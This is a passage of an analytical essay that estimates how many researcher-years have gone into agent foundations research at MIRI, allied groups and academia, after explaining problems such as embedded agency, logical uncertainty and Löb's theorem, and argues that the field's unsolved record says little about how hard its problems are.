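# How much work has gone into agent foundations, and what that says about how hard its problems are

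## Agent foundations and the argument from small effort

Agent foundations is theoretical research, mainly mathematical and philosophical, on agency, reasoning, decision and goal stability. Researchers hope it will help them align very capable AI, which means building systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The main problems are still open. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and theorists close to it. MIRI is a small American non-profit that had a team working on these problems until June 2024.

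Some people conclude from this that the problems are extremely hard, and others that the researchers who took them on weren't able enough. A more mundane explanation is that only a few people ever tried.

### The problems

Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey by two MIRI researchers, illustrates this with a man called Alexei who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Theorists understand this kind of agent fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of such a player. No computer could run it, but it is clear what it would do. It would consider every computable environment, give the simpler ones more weight,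 and pick the action with the highest expected reward.

The survey's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change, as every real agent does. Embedded agency is the problem of working out what good reasoning is for Emmy. For example, a delivery robot's memory is a tiny part of the city it works in, so it can't store the whole city in detail. A complete map would also have to include the robot, its memory and the map itself. The textbook method of learning is to start with a list of possible worlds and rule out those that the evidence contradicts. The robot's list can't contain the true world, and many of the guarantees mathematicians have proved for this method therefore no longer apply.

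Logical uncertainty is a narrower problem in the same family. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, describes it as the challenge of giving reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, nobody can compute the digit of pi at position 10^100, and one in ten seems the right probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules out that answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and a reasoner who obeyed all the rules would already have to give a probability of 0 or 1.

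In decision theory, the difficulty is working out what would happen if an agent took an action that it won't take. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. To compare them, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an agent that can read its own program may be able to deduce which bill it will take, and taking the other is then impossible. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined in this case, because if A is an action that the agent knows it won't take, then P(A) = 0, and P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A) comes out as 0/0.

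Demski and Garrabrant describe a version in which the agent reliably takes the five. The agent searches for proofs about how much money it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that it would get more by taking the five than the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
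2. P is then true. The agent did get $5, and the half about the ten is true by default, since logicians count any "if" statement with a false first part as true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove that much about a sentence can prove the sentence itself. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ stands for "it is provable that".
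5. So a proof of P does exist, and the agent takes the five.

More thinking doesn't help, since a longer search only makes it more certain that the agent finds the bad proof.

The last example is Abram Demski's main research programme, which he calls "Tiling Agents" in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Its question is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. The name evokes a pattern that repeats from one tile to the next. For example, an AI that manages a hospital's drug supply under a strict limit on doses might be about to write a cleverer replacement. It can't predict every decision the replacement will make, so it has to trust the replacement on general grounds, such as what it knows of the replacement's goals.

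Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too. Suppose that both generations act only on what they can prove. Ideally, the first AI would approve its successor by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the successor reasons from the same axioms or stronger ones, such a proof would let the first AI prove every sentence, including false ones. The first AI can safely prove this only about a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, and that successor would be able to prove less than the first AI can.

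### MIRI from 2000 to 2024

Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first planned to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment.

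Scott Garrabrant, the mathematician who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides MIRI's agent foundations work into three periods and names each after a central figure: Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. The people changed almost completely from one period to the next. MIRI did little full-time technical research in the first period. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several of those years mainly explaining the problems of AI safety, through public writing and a conference series called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity. In Fallenstein's period the team worked largely on reflection, meaning how a system can reason about itself, and often used proof-searching agents like the one with the two bills. Under Garrabrant the team turned to embedded agents, and later to abstraction,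 which is roughly how a small mind can use a simplified model to reason about a large world.

Agent foundations was never MIRI's only work. The institute announced a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, in May 2016, and from 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this newer push had "largely failed". He was judging the 2017 programme, not agent foundations.

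MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It formally announced the change in a strategy update at the start of 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant's team would leave at the end of June. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to give significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. A little over a month after his job ended, Demski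 wrote that he planned to continue working on tiling agents with whatever money he could find.

MIRI's stated reason for closing the team was as much about deadlines as difficulty. A problem that needs forty years of work is hopeless if there are only ten, even if it is no harder than many problems that scientists have solved. So the closure is better evidence of what MIRI's leaders expected of the next few years than of how hard they thought the problems were.

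### Two conclusions from the record

The first conclusion is that the problems are very hard. "Difficulty" here means the number of researcher-years (years of full-time research by one person) that researchers of a stated ability would need to solve a problem. One commenter expressed this view clearly in early 2025, when readers of the forum LessWrong debated the essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The commenter had become pessimistic about solving the open technical problems even with a hundred years of work, partly because of how far the best agent foundations research had got in about the past ten years. That research had made real progress, for instance on logical uncertainty, but the commenter didn't think it was on track to be a clear tenth of what was needed. The commenter put the chance of success at perhaps 25%, given a century and the freedom to build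 up the field slowly, but was unsure whether it made sense to measure progress linearly like this.

The same commenter also drew the second conclusion, that the work needs more able people, and said that raising human intelligence had come to seem drastically more important. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong form of this view. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment doesn't look unsolvable in principle, but that humans are "nowhere close to solving it". They also think that people at the present level of ability can't tell a real solution from one that only feels real.

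The second conclusion matters because it supports a plan for human intelligence amplification, which means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means. According to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Yudkowsky's main hope for it is that very smart people will solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. On a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they ask biotechnologists, funders and regulators to get in touch. They say the new researchers might need decades to solve the problem itself, and that governments would first have to stop the race to superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen also discusses a risk that several people had raised with him, that some of the people made smarter might build dangerous AI.

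If MIRI's researchers failed because they lacked the ability, hiring more people like them would achieve little, and a plan on this scale starts to look reasonable. But if there were too few of them, the obvious remedy is to pay for more researchers like them, which is cheaper and can start at once. The two remedies can also go together. A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) on LessWrong objected to the end of the team, arguing that anyone who expects to leave the problem to a cleverer generation should want to leave them as much earlier work as possible.

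MIRI's record is only one argument for the plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares rarely use it in public. Their main argument is about judgement. Alchemists were confident that they could turn lead into gold, and had no reliable way of noticing that they were fooling themselves. Einstein got to general relativity from very slight evidence. Most sciences can tolerate alchemists, because their mistakes show up in experiments and do limited harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mistake about superintelligence would kill everyone. They therefore want researchers whose confidence matches how likely they are to be right, even before their ideas are tested. That argument would be about as strong if MIRI had never existed. The record could add the direct observation that gifted people tried and failed.

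### The argument

Whether the record can add that depends on a possible confound, a factor that could explain an outcome just as well as the explanation being tested. Suppose a gardener sows a new variety of tomato, waters it only twice all summer, gets no fruit, and blames the seed. Lack of water would explain the result just as well, so the failed crop is little evidence against the seed. To find out, she would have to water the same variety properly, or water a variety she trusts only twice, and see whether it fruits.

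For agent foundations, the suspected confound is small effort. In the discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, another participant countered the pessimist by pointing out that only a very small group had done the work. The participant argued that deep technical problems are usually solved by large groups, a handful of the greatest minds of a generation, or both, and that humanity had not yet made even a half-serious attempt.

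The argument has four premises. In them, "failure" means only that the main problems remain unsolved, not that the work was worthless. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), considers the agent foundations team a clear success for its time. The argument is meant to show only that we can't infer from the field's record whether its problems are easy or hard.

1. The effort was small. Garrabrant's own rough figure is an average of four publicly visible researchers at MIRI over a decade, and the premise also requires that allied theorists and academics didn't add so much that the total becomes large.

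2. Failure after small effort is weak evidence of difficulty. To take invented numbers, a problem that needs 300 researcher-years and one that needs 30,000 would both very probably still be open after 40. An observer who sees only that the problem is open after 40 has learned almost nothing about which of the two it is.

3. Part of the effort went to other questions. A general theory of agency would have to explain what a goal is, or what makes something an optimiser, for a bacterium as well as for a person. Much of MIRI's earlier work was on self-reference in systems that search for proofs. If that is a different enough subject, those years count only in part towards the general theory, and the relevant effort was smaller still. Garrabrant disagrees and thinks that all three periods had roughly the same target. The argument can survive without this premise, but it then has to count every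 year in full.

4. The record cannot separate low ability from low effort. This is the premise that bears on human intelligence amplification. A few researchers of a certain ability worked for a limited time and did not finish. More people of the same ability might have finished, and so might equally few people of greater ability. To tell these apart one would need something like the gardener's second bed: a much larger group no more gifted than MIRI's, or a more gifted group no larger, at work on the same problems.

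## How many researcher-years MIRI spent

The best-informed estimate of MIRI's effort is Garrabrant's average of four researchers over ten years, which makes 40 researcher-years. He gave it in December 2021, in an online discussion of what MIRI's slow progress shows about the field, and counted only people whose work was public enough for outsiders to learn something from their lack of progress.

Garrabrant was in a good position to know, since he had been on the team for six of those ten years. But he was speaking loosely ("like 4"), and his decade leaves out the years before 2012 and the team's last two and a half years. MIRI's annual reviews name most of the researchers and often give the month each one started, so we can recalculate the total from the staff lists and see whether it is near 40.

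### Whose time counts

The narrow count is the number of researcher-years that MIRI's own people put into public agent foundations research. Most of them were research fellows or assistant research fellows. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), research fellows have full-time permanent positions and assistant research fellows have junior positions with fixed terms of one or two years, much like a university's faculty and postdocs. Each counts as one full-time equivalent (FTE). These people also gave talks, taught at summer programmes and wrote papers. In 2016 they spent so long writing up results and proposals that Soares later called it one of the year's main errors. The count includes all this time because academics do the same things, and nobody subtracts them when counting the mathematicians in a department.

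Research associates are harder to count. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) describes them as mostly unpaid collaborators before 2015, some much more involved than others. After a successful fundraiser that summer, MIRI began to pay associates at other institutions to spend "significant amounts of time" on its projects. Garrabrant was one of these paid associates before he joined the staff, and there were six others, including Demski, Benson-Tilsen and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. The low count excludes associates, and the high count includes each paid associate as a quarter of an FTE. The quarter is a guess, but doubling it would add fewer than ten researcher-years to the total for all 24 years.

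Soares was a researcher at the start of 2015, then became executive director, a non-research role. By 2017 he was handing administration to Bourgon and communications to another colleague so that he could do more research, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). But the research he was most excited about in those years was unpublished, so both counts leave him out after he became director. Yudkowsky never ran the team in this way, but he had other work. In 2015 he was finishing a very long Harry Potter novel, and for late 2016 he planned to divide his time between research and explaining alignment theory to other people. He counts as half a researcher up to 2016 in the low count, and as a whole one in the high count.

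The biggest exclusion is the engineering-heavy research of 2017 to 2020, which MIRI mostly kept private. MIRI said this was mainly because publishing might speed up the development of general AI and leave less time for alignment, and because researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to weigh that danger for every new result. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares described the part he had cared about most as an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. That may sound close to agent foundations, and how close it was matters more than anything else in the calculation. For now, this count leaves out all of this research and the software engineers MIRI hired for it, following Garrabrant's rule of counting only public work.

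This count includes people only from when they started work, because MIRI often hired more slowly than it planned. In mid-2015 it aimed for roughly ten core researchers. In March 2017 it had seven fellows and assistant fellows, and expected to reach ten within three or four months. It also advertised for one or two specialists in type theory, a branch of logic closely tied to programming, but then left the job unfilled while it dealt with other recruits. Mihály Bárász had a job offer in 2015 and planned to join later, but MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) doesn't list Bárász among the 2017 research hires.

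### The count from 2001 to 2024

There is little evidence for the years up to 2012. MIRI (2024) says that from roughly 2006 it worked mainly on building communities concerned with clear thinking and existential risk. But Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had published in-depth writing on how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, and in late 2012 Fallenstein made a notable proposal about how a reasoning system could trust its successor. In 2017, MIRI's staff still thought of this proposal as perhaps the last big step on that problem before 2016. The work over these twelve years adds up to 3 researcher-years if it took a quarter of one person's time, or 12 if it took one person's full time.

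MIRI began full-time technical research in 2013. At the start of 2015, its team was Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Three people working throughout 2013 and 2014 would make 6 researcher-years, but the true figure could be half that if the team grew gradually.

The 2015 records are detailed enough to count researchers' time in months. Patrick LaVictoire arrived in March, Jessica Taylor in August, Andrew Critch in September and Garrabrant in December. If each started on the first of the month, they worked a combined 20 months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky add 1.5 to 2, and Soares may add another half year from before he became director. The total is 3.2 to 4.2 researcher-years, and counting the newly paid associates could raise the upper figure to nearly 5.

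MIRI therefore had six researchers at the beginning of 2016, and they all worked on agent foundations until the machine-learning agenda began under Taylor in May. MIRI (2016) repeated in August that the researchers would split their time. In a newsletter that summer, posted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, MIRI said that half of the team would work on machine learning and the other half would stay with agent foundations. Six people for five months and three for the remaining seven make 4.25 researcher-years. Subtracting half of Yudkowsky's time leaves about 4, and adding the six associates instead gives about 6.

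In 2017 the researchers on the machine-learning agenda left on good terms for other projects, and MIRI hired Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat. These three and Garrabrant seem to have been the core of the public team from then on. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant mentioned "Sam and Abram and Tsvi" as the colleagues he had been practising working with. The low count has three FTEs a year from 2017 to 2020, because some of the four started partway through 2017 and any of them may have spent time on work that MIRI didn't publish. The high count has six FTEs a year: all four researchers for every year, one FTE for other research staff whose time MIRI's reviews don't divide by subject, and one for the associates who hadn't joined the staff.

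MIRI describes its support for agent foundations in 2021 and 2022 as "smaller-scale", and three to five FTEs a year seems about right for 2021 to 2023. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that in the first half of 2024, the final six months, much of his research time was taken up by discussions about the team's future, and later by grant applications and job hunting. That half-year comes to about 1 researcher-year if his colleagues lost as much time as he did, and about 2 if they didn't.

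| Period | Low | High | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 3 | 12 | Almost no record of research time |
| 2013–2014 | 3 | 6 | Unclear how fast the team reached three people |
| 2015 | 3 | 5 | Yudkowsky's other work, Soares's change of job, associates |
| 2016 | 4 | 6 | Yudkowsky's other work, associates |
| 2017–2020 | 12 | 24 | Staff who may have worked on both public and unpublished research |
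| 2021–2023 | 9 | 15 | Size of the team after MIRI cut back |
| January–June 2024 | 1 | 2 | Time lost to the team's closure |
| **Total** | **35** | **70** | |

For 2012 to 2021, the decade Garrabrant's estimate covers, these figures add up to between 25 and 47 researcher-years. His estimate of 40 is in the upper part of that range but believable, especially since he was probably counting people without subtracting the time they spent on other things. Using his 40 for that decade and the table for the other years gives a total of 50 to 63. The table alone gives a midpoint of a little over 52. A central estimate of about 55 fits both.

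This is very little work for an institute that existed for 24 years, and lack of money explains only part of it. In 2017 MIRI raised more than $5.8 million, about two-fifths of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1 million. It could have paid for a much larger agent foundations team if it had wanted one and had found the people. MIRI explained that agent foundations recruits had needed to match the existing researchers extremely closely in "research taste", their sense of which questions and approaches were promising. It said the new projects offered more guidance about what to do next, so it could relax that requirement and hire from a wider range of good mathematicians and engineers. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says again that the new directions benefited more from a larger team and needed skills that were much easier to hire for. MIRI therefore grew mostly outside agent foundations.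 This suggests that more funding alone may not produce much more agent foundations research, since MIRI had the money in 2017 and still found this kind of researcher hard to hire.

### What MIRI's budget implies

Figures in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review let us check the staff lists against MIRI's spending. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years and estimated that this would let it hire four to six more full-time researchers, which is $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015 would pay for 4.4 to 6.6 researchers. This roughly matches the staff lists, which show three researchers at the start of the year and six at the end.

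The estimate based on money is, if anything, too high. Open Philanthropy's figure is the cost of an additional researcher, but a non-profit has to pay for an office, accountants and fundraising before it can add anyone. Some of MIRI's income was also for other subjects. In 2015, for example, donors earmarked about $80,000 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project.

Soares also told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and the operations, fundraising and security staff. That is $333,000 to $444,000 per core researcher, including everyone else's costs. At that rate, $1.65 million pays for 3.7 to 5 core researchers, which is almost exactly the number in the staff lists for 2015.

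The check also works for the next two years, but only for MIRI's total number of researchers. The 2016 budget of $1.75 million was enough for 4.7 to 7 researchers at Open Philanthropy's price, and MIRI had six for most of the year. Spending of $2.1 million in 2017 would cover 5.6 to 8.4, and MIRI had seven fellows and assistant fellows that March. But the budget doesn't show which agenda the researchers were working on. From mid-2016 about half of them were on machine learning, so converting the whole budget into agent foundations researchers would overstate their number by about a factor of two.

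Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research and gave $500,000 instead of a two-year grant of $3 million. If it had made the larger grant, and everyone MIRI hired with the money had worked on agent foundations, they would have added 8 to 12 researcher-years over the two years, or 15% to 22% of the central estimate for MIRI's entire history.

The method fails badly for 2019 to 2023. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year in that period. At $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher per year, that would mean 14 to 31 researchers every year, or 72 to 154 researcher-years in total. The table gives 15 to 27 researcher-years for the same five years.

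MIRI (2019) expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020 and a budget of about $6.8 million for that year, or $340,000 per team member, which is well within the range Open Philanthropy had used in 2016. But only about a fifth of the team belonged to the core public agent foundations group. The others included Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who was trying to make programming languages highly reliable and efficient, and Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had come from Google and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger did publish theoretical work, but it was about how to keep a particular scheme for training powerful AI systems safe. MIRI also spent some of the money on finding new people. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2019, each four and a half days long with all expenses paid, and planned ten more for 2020.

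After 2020, MIRI's budget is no longer a good guide even to its total number of researchers. MIRI was cutting back its alignment research by then, but it still spent $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest figure of the five years. Its activities in 2021 and 2022 included searching for a new strategy, holding long discussions with other people in the field, and helping to set up a co-working space for other organisations. Its 2023 spending also covers the turn to public awareness and governance.

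### Two ways to get a much larger number

A dataset of AI safety organisations posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 lists MIRI under agent foundations, with 10 FTEs, a founding date of 2000 and a closing date of 2024. Ten FTEs over 24 years would be 240 researcher-years, more than four times the central estimate.

The dataset's compiler wanted to measure the growth of the whole AI safety field, and gave each organisation one staff figure for its entire existence. That is a reasonable shortcut for 70 organisations, most of them only a few years old. For MIRI, it means counting ten agent foundations researchers every year, including 2004, when the institute had only just turned to alignment, and 2009, when it was mainly building a community. Ten is a poor estimate for later years too. MIRI had three researchers at the start of 2015 and seven in early 2017, and by the time its research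 staff passed ten, many of them were working on something else. Even without the years before 2013, the total is 115 researcher-years, far above the high count.

Multiplying the number of people who have worked on these problems by the number of years also overstates the total, because it assumes that everyone worked for the whole period. Thirty people over two decades would come to 600 researcher-years. A few dozen is roughly the right number of people. MIRI's reviews and updates for 2015 to 2017 name 21, of whom 14 were on the research staff at some point, four more were associates and three were interns. That doesn't include people who only came to a workshop or helped with a single paper.

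But few of those 21 people stayed long, and only Yudkowsky was there from the beginning. Ryan Carey, an assistant fellow, joined in September 2016 to work on machine learning, and the people on that agenda had left by the end of 2017. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman were interns who tidied up older results. If the 21 had done all the work since 2001, the central estimate of 55 researcher-years would come to about two and a half years each, which is often less time than a PhD in mathematics takes.

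Short stays also meant that MIRI kept having to teach newcomers what the problems are and what others had already tried. The annual reviews don't record how long newcomers took to learn this, and their first year counts as a full year in the table. So 55 researcher-years split among many people probably produced less progress than the same number of years from a stable team of four would have.

### The unpublished programme

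The narrow count therefore comes to between 35 and 70 researcher-years, most likely around 55, which is equivalent to ten people working for five and a half years. The range is wide mainly because records are thin for 2001 to 2012, and because it is hard to tell who was working on what from 2017 to 2020. Better records for those periods could move the total by perhaps ten or fifteen researcher-years.

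Including the unpublished programme could raise the total much further. MIRI's total research staff grew from seven people in early 2017 to 11 at the end of that year, 19 at the end of 2019 and 20 in early 2020. Rough averages of 9, 12, 16 and 20 for the years 2017 to 2020 give 57 researcher-years. Public agent foundations staff, excluding associates, account for 12 to 20 of these. That leaves 37 to 45 for everything else, nearly as much as MIRI's public agent foundations work in its whole history. If all of it belonged in the count, the total would rise to between 80 and a little over 100.

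Surely not all of this work counts as agent foundations. Kmett's programming languages don't, and neither do the hours engineers spent on prototypes. MIRI listed the new directions separately from agent foundations, which it said it was still pursuing. But some of the unpublished work sounds a lot like theory. In 2019, Soares's example of what progress felt like was discovering that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings and hierarchies. He said that much of his time, more than he had hoped, was going into becoming less confused, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later he reported that the project had failed, and he wasn't sure why.

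That admission also weakens the original reason for leaving the programme out. Garrabrant counted only public researchers because outsiders can't draw conclusions from the silence of people who don't publish. But outsiders have known since December 2020 how this research turned out, even if they don't know what it was. Whether those years should count now depends on how much of the work was about the same questions as the public research. If half of it was, the total would be between 57 and 88 researcher-years. Half is only an illustration, and only the people who did the work could give a real figure.

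## How many researcher-years others spent

Several small groups outside MIRI have also worked on agent foundations, most of them starting after 2020, and some MIRI researchers continued independently after the institute closed their team in 2024. Adding their time to MIRI's roughly 55 researcher-years gives the middle count. It stops at the end of 2025, because most of what the groups have published about 2026 is plans, and it includes only human work.

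### Counting people and counting hours

None of these groups published staff lists as detailed as MIRI's. The best substitute is a yearly catalogue of AI safety research that gives a rough number of FTEs for each line of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) warns that its compilers specialize in almost none of the work it covers and spent only about an hour on each entry. For many small theory groups, it gives only a range of "1-10". Three of the groups in the middle count have that figure for 2024, so together they had between 3 and 30 researchers. The 2025 edition gives the same range for tiling agents and names only Abram Demski there.

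A single number can mislead more than a wide range. The dataset that gave MIRI 10 FTEs for 24 years also lists Dovetail, a small agent foundations group founded by Alex Altair, with 5 FTEs and a founding date of 2022. That would be 20 researcher-years over four years. But when the 2024 review listed Dovetail as "1-10", Altair wrote in to say that the average for the year was 2.

The figure of five may be a head count. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, written in early 2025, describes a group of five: Altair and four paid fellows. The fellows could choose their own hours and worked fewer than Altair had planned for. By mid-February they had put in about 1,000 hours between them, which is half a researcher-year if a working year has 2,000 hours. They spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, as had the participants in an earlier project Altair ran.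 The dataset's figure could be closer to the truth for 2025, when Dovetail was growing, but it can't be right for the group's whole existence.

Grant totals are no better a guide to researcher-years. Altair paid the fellows $25 an hour, or about $50,000 for a full year. Converting Dovetail's grants into researcher-years using Open Philanthropy's estimate of MIRI's cost per researcher would give a figure that is off by a factor of five or more.

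### The allied theorists

Vanessa Kosoy, a former paid associate of MIRI, leads the longest-running of the groups, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). It is developing a mathematical theory of agents that learn, and hopes eventually to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. The dataset dates CORAL to 2017. The 2023 edition of the catalogue, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, lists 2 FTEs for this research, and the next two editions list 3. But in an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists a team of two and asks for money to hire a third. The low count includes Kosoy alone through 2022 and two people from 2023. The high count includes two people through 2023 and three after that. This makes 12 to 20 researcher-years, about one of which is already in MIRI's high count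 because of Kosoy's time as an associate.

John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstraction, the idea that the world's structure makes some simplified descriptions better than others. Wentworth's example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that, after a short time, an observer can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, volume and number of particles. A human and a superintelligence should therefore both describe the gas in these terms. If the same is true of more complicated things, people have a better chance of understanding the concepts inside an AI.

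Wentworth has published yearly plans for this research since about 2021. The low count includes him from that year and Lorell from 2023. It leaves out three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 when, according to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), both were trying to turn the theory into something people could use. The high count includes those months and starts two years earlier for Wentworth and one year earlier for Lorell. The result is 7 to 11 researcher-years.

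Counting one FTE for Dovetail in each of 2022 and 2023 and two in 2024 gives 4 researcher-years. In 2025 the group won a grant from ARIA, a British government research funder. Dovetail (2025) planned to have Altair and Alfred Harwood lead roughly four to six other people, working half-time to full-time, for ten weeks at first. Even six people working full-time for ten weeks would add only a little over one researcher-year. Two to four FTEs for 2025 seems reasonable, which brings the total to 6 to 8 researcher-years, well under half of what the dataset implies. The advertisement *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026) shows that Dovetail was still recruiting for ten-week places in May 2026.

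Orthogonal, which the dataset dates to 2023, aims to specify a goal for an AI entirely in mathematics, so that nothing depends on how the AI interprets human concepts. When Tamsin Leake announced it, several researchers intended to work on it full-time and several more were considering it. The 2023 review lists "3?" FTEs, and the dataset lists 1. A rough range is 2 researcher-years (one person for two years) to 9 (three people for three years).

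The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, is harder to classify. Its theorists want to predict when an unfamiliar input will make a neural network misbehave. This resembles logical uncertainty, because the network's response to each input is already fixed and the difficulty is estimating it without trying every input. But they study trained networks, and much of their work is closer to interpretability, the study of what those networks are computing. The dataset lists 4 FTEs for ARC, and the 2024 review lists six people. Over five years, counting a quarter of four people's time gives 5 researcher-years, and counting half of six people's time gives 15.

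The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, could distort the count more than any other organisation. The dataset lists 10 FTEs there from 2005 onwards, or about 190 researcher-years, which is more than all the other groups in the middle count combined. But it classes them as miscellaneous technical safety research, and much of the institute's work was on ethics, policy and other dangers to humanity. Some of it was clearly agent foundations, such as Stuart Armstrong's work on how to make an AI that lets people correct it. My guess is that the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers worked on agent foundations there for ten years, which makes 5 to 15 researcher-years.

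MIRI expected the members of the team it closed to continue as independent researchers. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* asked how they were "going to eat". Demski took a while to find funding. His *Understanding Trust*, a funding proposal written in late 2024 and later posted on the site Manifund, says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $10,000 but turned down his main application. A private donor then provided funding. By the *Understanding Trust project update* in January 2026, Demski had funding for 2025 and 2026.

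When Demski wrote his proposal, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling agents, apart from students he planned to teach. He put a 75% chance on spending at least 60% of his own time on the subject in the coming year, and expected to spend a good part of the rest applying his ideas to language models. So at the end of 2024, one of the field's central problems had perhaps three-fifths of a full-time researcher, plus students. A fair estimate for all the former staff together is 2 to 6 researcher-years over the eighteen months to the end of 2025. The upper figure assumes that four people worked full-time throughout.

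The largest uncertainty is how much time unpaid people spent. Much early work on decision theory appeared on LessWrong, where Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, which agent foundations researchers still build on. Demski attended a MIRI workshop in 2012, five years before he joined the staff. Ten people who each spend one working day every two weeks on the subject add up to one FTE. Half an FTE to two FTEs a year since 2010 would add up to 8 to 32 researcher-years, and nobody has records that could narrow this range.

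| Allied theorists, to the end of 2025 | Low | High | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's group | 12 | 20 | Unclear when a second and third person joined |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 7 | 11 | Starting dates |
| Dovetail | 6 | 8 | Hours worked in 2025 |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 9 | Surveys disagree about its size |
| ARC, relevant part | 5 | 15 | How much of the work counts |
| Future of Humanity Institute, relevant part | 5 | 15 | How much of the work counts |
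| Former MIRI staff | 2 | 6 | Few records since the team closed |
| Unpaid theorists | 8 | 32 | No records |
| **Total** | **47** | **116** | |

Adding MIRI's 35 to 70 researcher-years and removing the overlap with Kosoy gives a middle count of roughly 80 to 185, most likely around 135. Including half of MIRI's unpublished programme would add about 20 more. The allied theorists together probably did more work than MIRI, but the field was still tiny. The dataset has 620 FTEs at technical safety organisations active in 2025, and only 8 are at groups classed as agent foundations, even with Dovetail counted as 5.

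A looser definition of an ally could raise the count. The 2023 review lists 4 to 8 FTEs for researchers who use causal models to study agents, and 7 for FOCAL, a university laboratory that works on game theory for AI systems. Five years at their combined size would add 55 to 75 researcher-years. Most of these people work at universities or at Google DeepMind and publish in academic venues, so they fit better in the wide count, which adds academic work on the same questions.

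### Decades of academic work

The claim that "the effort was small" is hardest to defend on the wide count, because academics were working on these problems long before MIRI existed. Philosophers have argued for decades about Newcomb's problem, which asks how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Logicians and philosophers have written at length about logical omniscience, the problem that standard models of belief make everyone believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Economists and computer scientists study bounded rationality, or how agents with limited time and information decide. Logicians have studied self-reference since well before Löb's theorem. If all of this counts, MIRI's researchers joined a large field late, and its open problems have remained open after far more than 135 researcher-years of work.

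Logical omniscience is the easiest of the four to estimate. A search for the phrase on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, returns 954 works (*Results for 'Logical Omniscience'*). Some of them surely mention the problem only in passing, so the low estimate counts a third of them and the high estimate counts them all. If an academic spends half of the working year on research and publishes one or two papers from it, each paper takes three to six months of full-time work. The total is then between 80 and 480 researcher-years. A middle estimate of 600 papers at four months each gives 200.

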